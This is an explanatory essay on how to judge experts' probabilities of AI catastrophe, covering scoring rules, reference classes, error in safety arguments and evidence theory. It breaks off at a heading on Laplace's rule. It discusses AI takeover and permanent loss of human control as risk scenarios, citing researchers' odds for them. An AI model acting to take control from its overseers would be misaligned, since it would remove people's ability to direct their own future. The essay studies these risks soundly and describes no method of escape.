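# How to weigh expert warnings and reassurances about the risks of advanced AI

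## The problem and the basic concepts

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous advanced AI could become. Some think it may kill everyone within years, while others with the same training and standing think this fear has no basis. Governments, journalists and ordinary readers have to decide how much weight to give each side, and most of them cannot check the technical claims. They can still ask what exactly a claim asserts, how accurate similar experts' past forecasts have been, and what might have led the speaker to overestimate or underestimate the risk. Research on forecasting, probability and the psychology of risk is relevant to all three questions.

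On the morning of 10 September 2026, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that leading figures in the field had backed a warning from a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, a major AI company. The same day Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that they need not worry about that scenario. Three weeks later Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reported a flatter dismissal from LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are among the best-known people giving the warning, so counting prizes will not settle the disagreement.

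### When, how bad, and what to do

Expert warnings and reassurances often address several questions at once: when powerful AI will come (a forecast of this is called a "timeline"), how bad its effects could be, and what anyone should do about it. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, addressed all three in two sentences the week he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His statement combines a claim about timing, a claim about harm, and a judgment about acceptable risk. That judgment depends on what people value and the drawbacks of the alternatives, so technical knowledge alone can't settle it.

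The parts also come with different degrees of confidence. According to Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI*, Christiano cited OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, but gave a personal range of several months to several years. Christiano's statement about harm was firmer, though conditional. If developers build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at almost everything) without better methods of alignment (making a system pursue the goals its makers intend), Christiano expects humans to lose control of it permanently.

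Two months later Christiano gave separate answers on timing, harm and remedy. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* summarizes his timing estimate as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year. The introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano's remedy was to slow down now.

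A listener can accept any one of these and reject the others. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive eventually and that AI already does harm, but he finds no convincing account of how it would wipe out humanity. Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity* quotes the computing professor Hussein Abbass, who calls the doom percentages "absolutely unscientific" and the situation controllable, but still wants governments to regulate. Someone else might accept Christiano's odds in full and still oppose a pause, believing that a rival country would not join it.

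Some famous statements about AI risk give no probability or date for the harm they describe. One example is the one-sentence declaration in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who sees even odds of extinction within ten years could sign it, and so could someone who sees a 1% chance this century. The signatures are good evidence that many eminent people think the risk deserves priority, but poor evidence of how large they think it is.

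### Probability as degree of belief

When a forecaster gives human extinction a probability of 10%, the number is a degree of belief, not a frequency observed in past cases. It measures how strongly the forecaster expects the event, on a scale from 0 (certain that it will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). Someone with a degree of belief of 0.1 should find the event about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten, and should be equally happy to have a prize depend on either. (A prize that depends on extinction is worthless, which is one reason why it is hard to elicit honest beliefs about it.) Hinton seems to use the number in this way in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, where he says that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% for AI killing all humans within a decade seems not unreasonable.

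Degrees of belief can differ from person to person, but they must follow the rules of probability. The probabilities of outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility must add up to 1, and no event can be more probable than a wider event that contains it.

Like Abbass, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to such numbers. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she insists that scientific claims must be open to disproof. This objection is strong against a single forecast, since people still being alive in 2036 would neither prove nor disprove Hinton's 10%. It is weaker against a forecaster who has made hundreds of forecasts, because anyone can compare the whole set with what happened.

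### Calibration and the two scores

Comparing expert warnings and reassurances begins with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster says 70%, the event happens about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters began testing their calibration early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%, and only 50% of the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts were informative, since rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, but the forecaster needed to adjust the probabilities.

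Calibration alone is a weak test. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A scoring rule tests calibration and discrimination together by penalizing each forecast once the outcome is known. Two rules are the most widely used. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in their review of the field, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses one and its rival Metaculus uses the other.

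The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier's original formula also added the squared error for "no rain", so it ranged from 0 to 2, while the modern form ranges from 0 to 1. Readers comparing published scores need to know which version was used.

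The logarithmic score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the same 70% forecast scores −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if it rains and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. The two rules diverge for small probabilities, which are often the subject of the dispute about AI.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event does not |
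|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.001 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%, whether or not the event occurs. The logarithmic score distinguishes them well only if the event occurs. Its penalty then grows without limit as the stated probability approaches zero, so a forecaster who calls something impossible and sees it happen can never make up for the penalty with later forecasts. Over a thousand such questions, a forecaster who always says 1% expects ten events and one who always says 0.1% expects one, so it takes hundreds of settled questions to tell the two apart. Waghmare and Ziegel add that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule means deciding which errors matter most.

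Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. For the Brier score, suppose someone believes an event has probability q but announces p. Their expected penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The announcement doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 10% but says 50% to rouse the public raises their expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.25. A cruder rule that used the plain distance between p and the outcome as the penalty would not be proper, because anyone who believed 10% would do best by announcing zero. Brier had this kind of problem in mind, since weather forecasters were "hedging" by forecasting something other than what they expected in order to score better under the verification system.

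Most public statements about AI risk cannot be scored for accuracy. "Zero concerns" describes a state of mind, and "meaningful risk" gives no probability. Forecasts of extinction have the further problem that no one would be left to score them if they came true. Any track record a forecaster on this subject has must therefore come from smaller, nearer-term questions.

### Reference classes, domain experts and superforecasters

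A forecaster with no special insight into a case can start from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for the new one. For rain, it might be all the days at that place in that season. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the real forecaster scored 0.19. The difference measures what the forecaster knew beyond the long-run frequency.

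Weather forecasters can compare today with thousands of similar days, but for advanced AI it is hard even to choose the reference class. In the Gulf News article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the news agency AFP that chimpanzees could probably not explain how humans might wipe them out. His comparison suggests a class of cases in which a more intelligent species meets a less intelligent one, and the record of such encounters is grim. A sceptic may prefer the class of past predictions that the world was about to end, all of which failed. The answer depends on which class is chosen. Specialists use the term deep uncertainty for situations in which people cannot agree on the right model, the possible outcomes or their probabilities, and disagreement over the reference class is one example.

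Domain experts and superforecasters both offer to improve on a raw frequency. A domain expert is chosen for knowledge of AI or another subject, regardless of forecasting record. A superforecaster has a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, usually on geopolitics, but may know little about AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute's account of a tournament it held in 2022, describes the two groups as having distinctive claims to knowledge about the future. Knowing how a neural network learns gives domain experts no practice in judging how governments will react to it. Superforecasters' accuracy on questions such as next year's elections has not been tested on forecasts about the end of the century. Marcus raises the first problem against the people who warn, doubting that staff at AI companies know much about how the world works outside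 their technical field. The same problem applies equally to reassurances from cognitive scientists and builders of neural networks.

### Different disasters under one name

Even a carefully estimated probability is useful only if readers know which event it refers to. In the forecasting studies, "catastrophe" means an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, or about 830 million of the 8.3 billion now alive. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the 2022 tournament, probably nothing in recorded history would qualify, since the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. "Extinction" in the same tournament meant that the population falls below 5,000, so there could still be survivors. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, uses the word literally and spoke to Scripps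 News of "the last human drawing the last breath".

Permanent disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to direct their own future and never get it back, whether or not anyone dies. "AI takeover" and "loss of control" usually refer to this. A takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable would be disempowerment but not a catastrophe, while an engineered plague that killed 15% of people and left governments standing would be the reverse. A forecaster may therefore sensibly give either one the higher probability. Extinction within five years would also be a catastrophe, so its probability could not be higher than that of catastrophe.

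The phrase "existential risk" covers several outcomes. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives the usual definition, which includes both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why philosophers wanted the wider term. A totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to control the whole world forever might be about as bad as extinction, though the species would survive. Greaves also points out that the replacement of humans by other intelligent and sentient beings need not count as a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Two people who agree on what will happen could therefore give different estimates of existential risk because they value the outcome differently.

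News reports conflate these events. The headline on Chivers's report mentions a warning of human extinction, but the line beneath it quotes Christiano on loss of control. The worst harm in Christiano's statement, as Mint quotes it, is that "most people could die". That would be a catastrophe if it happened quickly, but it would not be extinction.

Estimates are even harder to compare when their deadlines and conditions differ. Hinton gave a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, while Christiano gave a 50% chance of an AI takeover if people build AI as fast as they can. One person could hold both views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener accepts Christiano's estimate, thinks there is a 40% chance that people will build AI that fast, and puts the risk of takeover at 10% if they are more careful. The overall chance of takeover is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.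 If two in five takeovers led to human extinction, and all this happened within the decade, the chance of extinction through takeover would be 0.4 × 0.26, or about 10%, the same as Hinton's figure.

### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

The risk from advanced AI can't be measured directly, so the evidence is indirect, and each kind has a limitation. Philosophical argument can clarify whether an unprecedented event has a probability at all, but not what that probability is. Models of AI timelines use trends to estimate when advanced AI will arrive, but the estimates change with the assumptions. Surveys record what researchers believe without showing whether they are right. In forecasting tournaments, domain experts and superforecasters answer the same questions under a scoring rule, but the most important questions will not resolve for decades. Past forecasts about AI can be checked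 against outcomes, but they mostly concern what the technology can do and seldom how many people it will harm. Historical warnings and reassurances about other dangers can also be compared with what happened, but somebody has to choose which cases to count.

Psychological experiments on fear, and studies of how people close to a technology judge it, are evidence about the person giving a warning or reassurance. They can explain why that person might be wrong, but they don't show that the person is wrong. An insider may be right whether frightened or calm. Different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so two kinds that support the same conclusion should persuade a listener more than additional evidence of either kind. Another survey of the same researchers, for example, would repeat any error in the first.

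## Whether an unprecedented risk can be given a probability

AI has never caused human extinction, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that the published probabilities are little more than guesses and that governments should not act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask to see the evidence. They accept that a one-off event can have a probability in principle, and they don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. They object to restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, that rest on a number nobody can justify to the people who would bear the burden.

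### Past cases, theory and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic only by pointing to past cases, reasoning from a theory, or asking for trust in the forecaster's judgement. Insurers use past cases when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Comparable cases are harder to choose for political events. In 2015, a forecaster wondering whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared it with failed negotiations, countries quitting international agreements, or forced changes of currency. People estimating the risk of extinction from AI have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on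 the main unknowns, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they would lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The future of AI depends on technical progress and on governments, and no comparable theory exists for either. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find this assumption much shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it does not address loss of control.

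The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good record on questions such as elections is a reason to trust a forecaster on extinction. They also suspect that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing against anyone who treats a 10% estimate as a measurement. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore judgement altogether, because people can judge a risk by combining weak past cases with partial theories. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They also forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

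Another reader argued that any probability of extinction from AI includes a guess about how careful people will be, and that better data would not remove the guess. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that humans do nothing about it. That assumption does not work for AI, because AI would not exist without human activity, and companies try to make their systems controllable since customers want products that work.

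### Acting without a number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $100 billion and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. If the government values each of 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, the measure is worth its cost whenever the risk is above about 1 in 8,300. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if it has never estimated a probability.

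This calculation doesn't need an exact probability, only a view on whether the risk is above or below the threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same idea to argue that even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions and urgent research.

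Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such arithmetic because the stakes are so large that almost any made-up probability will justify drastic action. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God is to exist. In the example above, the claim that the measure would cut the risk by a tenth is also a guess, and a measure that backfired would have a negative value. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, similarly argues that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against a risk that is far from certain. This burden of proof is a reasonable principle for deciding who has to persuade whom before the state uses its power, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is.

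Some critics of probability would compare the options without it. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends proposing several courses of action, criticizing each in proportion to the importance of the decision, and choosing the one that best survives. This may work well when the criticisms are decisive. But if one plan might kill everyone and another would certainly slow medical research, people still have to judge how likely the first plan is to kill everyone.

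The blogger Scott Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, defends numerical probabilities mainly because they are clearer than words. An engineer could call both a trip to Pluto and a trip to the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 "very unlikely", although the Andromeda trip would need new physics. Percentages distinguish the two, and let people compare their views without first agreeing on what "very" means. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* adds that numbers make forecasters accountable, because others can check who has been accurate about AI progress. Alexander rejects the complaint that a precise figure implies knowledge the speaker doesn't have. He argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows.

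### The safe uncertainty fallacy

A year earlier, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander had criticized the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", which he called the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He was criticizing Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In an essay that the Free Press reprinted as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), Cowen had recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

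Alexander could not find a version of Cowen's argument that worked. If Cowen meant that major inventions have never destroyed humanity, someone could answer that each new species of human ancestor wiped out the less intelligent one before it, which would make the base rate close to 100%. (This record is less clear than Alexander suggests, since an older species may have evolved into a newer one.) If Cowen meant that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, the result depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Alexander imagines a 100-mile alien starship approaching Earth. People could think of dozens of harmless reasons for its visit, but thinking of a dozen more would not make the ship any safer. Alexander compares a third reading, that an unproven danger counts as zero, to doctors announcing that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans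 before anyone had studied the matter.

Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. Under it, someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But if the possible outcomes are extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither, the rule gives each one 50%, for a total of 150%. In a later essay, Alexander largely avoids the problem by denying that anyone is so ignorant. People know that the world has survived for a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it, which suggests starting with a low figure. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts, which suggests raising it. Alexander arrived at 33% in 2023, but others who weigh the same facts arrive at very different figures.

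Cowen replied within days, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that Alexander had grossly misrepresented the essay. Its central point was that people could not choose stability, so they might as well get some benefit from the upheaval. Americans had lived for decades with physical safety and without radical technological change, and Cowen expected that period to end whatever anyone decided about AI. Businesses and armed forces already wanted the technology, several institutions already had it, and a pause would risk letting China take the lead. Cowen had also funded work on alignment, and thought developers could not make AI much safer until they had seen more of it.

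Cowen also appealed to Knightian uncertainty, named after Frank Knight, who separated risks with known odds from situations in which nobody knows the odds. Cowen thinks that long chains of argument create an illusion of predictability in such situations. They also tend towards pessimism, because it is much easier to describe how something might break than how a whole society will adapt. This is a useful warning about how people reason, and it should reduce a listener's confidence in any detailed story of doom.

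Cowen can fairly be read as saying "we are going ahead anyway, so let us gain from it", which is not the fallacy. But this argument needs forecasts too. Cowen wrote that the good effects of AI would considerably outweigh the bad, and that no international cooperation was on the table. Radical agnosticism about the effects of new technology gives no obvious basis for the first claim, and should make an optimist less sure of a good outcome. The second claim is a confident prediction about politics. A comment under *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argues that although nobody could have foreseen what nuclear power would do to society over a century, engineers can say in advance that a certain reactor design might melt down.

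Alexander answered the claim that nobody can stop AI with an analogy to climate change, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) recounts in *AI #6*. If China will not stop burning coal, it is harder to prevent global warming, seriously so, but that does not show warming is harmless, and countries have managed to reduce emissions anyway. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question from whether anyone can prevent the danger, and Cowen's best arguments are about prevention.

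### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even a forecaster with a detailed theory can be wrong about the theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small probabilities. When a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The reader wants the probability overall. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the rules of probability give:

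P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term covers the case where the argument is sound and the disaster happens anyway. The second covers the case where the argument is wrong.

Suppose the report looks so solid that a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of being wrong, and that the disaster has only one chance in a thousand of happening if the report is wrong. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If a report concludes that a disaster is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but the second term remains.

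One chance in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many wrong papers never face retraction. They suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which generates additional heat.
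- **Model.** The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their paper was prompted by the fear that particle colliders might create something that would destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how a team of physicists first put the risk, under one set of assumptions, below 1 in 5,000 and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After a critic pointed out problems in the analysis, they revised the bound to 1 in 50,000 and withdrew their judgement about what was acceptable. One physicist later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*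 (2017) responds that when a safety assessment gives such a low figure, the ceiling on the risk is essentially the chance that the assessment is wrong, perhaps 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. This ceiling is very loose, because the risk itself is that chance multiplied by the chance of disaster if the assessment is wrong, and something is usually still safe even if the proof of its safety contains a mistake. In one of the collider arguments, correcting a real flaw produced an even lower bound.

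Ord and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it. The second is that the possibility of error never disappears. They reply that independent arguments reduce it. A later safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion that the collider is safe would be wrong only if all three arguments failed.

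The formula also applies to warnings. Cowen complains of "a nine-part argument" for doom. If each part is 90% likely to be right given the parts before it, the whole argument has a 39% chance of being sound. Suppose a listener thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if the argument is sound and 5% likely if it is not. The overall probability is then 0.39 × 0.95 + 0.61 × 0.05, or about 40%. Now suppose a reassuring expert's argument puts the risk at 1 in 10,000, and the same listener gives it a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the risk is again 5%. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.5%. In this example, allowing for doubt cuts the warning by more than half but leaves it very serious, and it makes the reassurance much weaker by raising the expert's estimate fiftyfold.

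Both results depend heavily on the invented 5% figure for the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can supply it. The correction is therefore much more useful for showing that an estimate is overconfident than for producing a final probability.

### Ranges

A forecaster who thinks a single figure is dishonest can give a range instead. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. Someone whose range is 1% to 20% would pay up to one cent for a ticket worth a dollar if the event happens, sell it for 20 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

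A range is enough for some decisions. The entire range of 1% to 20% lies above the threshold of 1 in 8,300 in the earlier example, so the forecaster can support the measure without choosing a figure. If another measure were justified only if the risk were above 5%, the range would not settle the decision, and the forecaster would need a further rule, such as preparing for the highest figure in the range. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit many estimates of the risk and do good even if it is negligible, which rules out policies that do good only if the risk is higher. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked why policies should not also have to do good if the risk is high.

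The possible error is also often larger in one direction. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that when an estimate is already high, the true risk cannot be a hundred times higher, but it could be a hundred times lower. This helps the sceptic less than it seems to, because the higher possibilities contribute most of the average. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the average is about 5%.

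### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants analysts to report evidence and ignorance separately. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, and explains it with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, but doesn't know what is on the other three.

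This person knows of only one side with a star, so the evidence supports a star on the next roll to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides certainly have no star, so the evidence allows at most 4/6, which Lohn calls Plausibility. Someone who assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones will give a probability of 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to ignorance, and it would close if the person turned the die over.

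Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1, [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, which equals C + I. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a suspect, the numbers for the suspect's guilt are [0.8, 0, 0.2]. The remaining 20% counts as ignorance rather than evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may accuse the right person by accident.

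Lohn turns a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance and using p = C/(C + N). For the die this gives (1/6)/(3/6), or 1/3. The same probability can come from very different states of knowledge. An expert who says 25% might mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], a well-understood risk like drawing a heart from a pack of cards, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which means almost no evidence either way.

Lohn applies this to a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The sceptics could have the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5], since 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001. The concerned group could have [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], since 0.0005/0.002 = 0.25. Belief in catastrophe is 0.0005 in both, so the groups would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the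 case against it and how much they don't know.

This shows what is mathematically possible, but nobody asked the two groups for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest different levels of Belief. The result also depends on the conversion rule, which gives odd results when there is little evidence. An expert with [0.001, 0, 0.999] has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet the rule gives a probability of 100%. Another common rule divides the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. It turns the sceptics' triplet into 25% and the concerned group's into 50%, which reduces the 250-fold gap to a twofold one.

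### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining expert judgments, and Lohn applies them to two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. An analyst must first decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are pure ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined ignorance covers only the case where both experts are ignorant, so its weight is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the other 0.32 is the combined Belief in catastrophe. Plausibility is 1 because neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe.

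Now suppose that the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, so that the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

- Both support catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03
- Both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29. Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, and Plausibility is the same because no ignorance is left. Yager's rule moves the conflict to ignorance, on the view that the experts know less than they think. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with Belief of 0.03 and Plausibility of 0.32.

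Lohn also considers an analyst who regards each expert as only 30% reliable and therefore multiplies the parts for and against by 0.3 and adds the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If the experts have read the same articles, their views are not independent, so Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
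|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same, shared evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Belief in catastrophe varies more than tenfold in the table even though the experts' stated confidence never changes, mostly because the analyst's assumptions about what they meant change. An interviewer could settle what they meant by asking them, which is the best argument for Lohn's advice that policymakers ask every expert how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

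Dempster's rule combines expert estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which is lower than either. Ordinary probability would give the same answer if both experts had started from 50% and each had found independent evidence that lowered their estimate. If both had started from 1% and found independent evidence that raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined probability would be about 81%. Combining expert opinions sensibly therefore requires knowing where the experts started and how much evidence they share.

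Dempster's rule can also produce a paradox, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh made famous. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%. Another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so a tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible. Dempster's rule discards everything else and gives the tumour 100%. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance.

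Ordinary probability would reach the same absurd certainty from the same inputs, because both doctors have given a probability of zero to something that might be true. The remedy, as Ord and colleagues recommend, is to allow for error. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 1% in a tumour and 47% in each of the other diagnoses.

### Whether one number is enough

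Lohn acknowledges that no rule is always best and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practised more. Lohn mainly wants to communicate risk better. A defender of ordinary probability can accept that aim and still say that a decision needs only one number. The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability multiplied by the harm, so the amount of evidence behind the probability does not affect it. In Alexander's example, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% both for a fair coin and for a coin that someone has biased in an unknown direction.

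The two coins differ in how much we would learn from a few more tosses, and risks can differ in the same way. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 100 units and that a measure costing 12 would prevent it. One forecaster is sure that the risk is 10%. Another thinks that it is either 20% or zero, with equal odds, depending on a disputed theory. Both expect to lose 10 units if they do nothing, so neither would pay 12 for the measure. Research that settles the dispute is worth nothing to the first forecaster, but the second should be willing to pay up to 4 units for it. If the theory is right, the second forecaster would pay 12 for the measure instead of expecting to lose 20, and if it is wrong, they would pay nothing, so their average cost would fall from 10 to 6.

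Ordinary probability can therefore represent ignorance as a spread of possible values around the single number, but this requires an assumption about how likely each value is. For the die, someone has to decide how likely a star is on each unseen side, and Lohn thinks such assumptions are rarely justified for AI. Belief and Plausibility avoid the assumption, but a range of 1/6 to 4/6 isn't enough to decide whether to accept a bet at even odds.

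## Forecasting AI timelines when the models disagree

A warning that humans could lose control of superintelligence within a few years depends on a forecast that superintelligence could exist by then, while many reassurances depend on it being decades away. No model of AI progress has a long enough track record to settle the question, so forecasters start with a crude rule, add evidence from trends, and combine models that disagree. Most of them forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

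### Laplace's rule of succession

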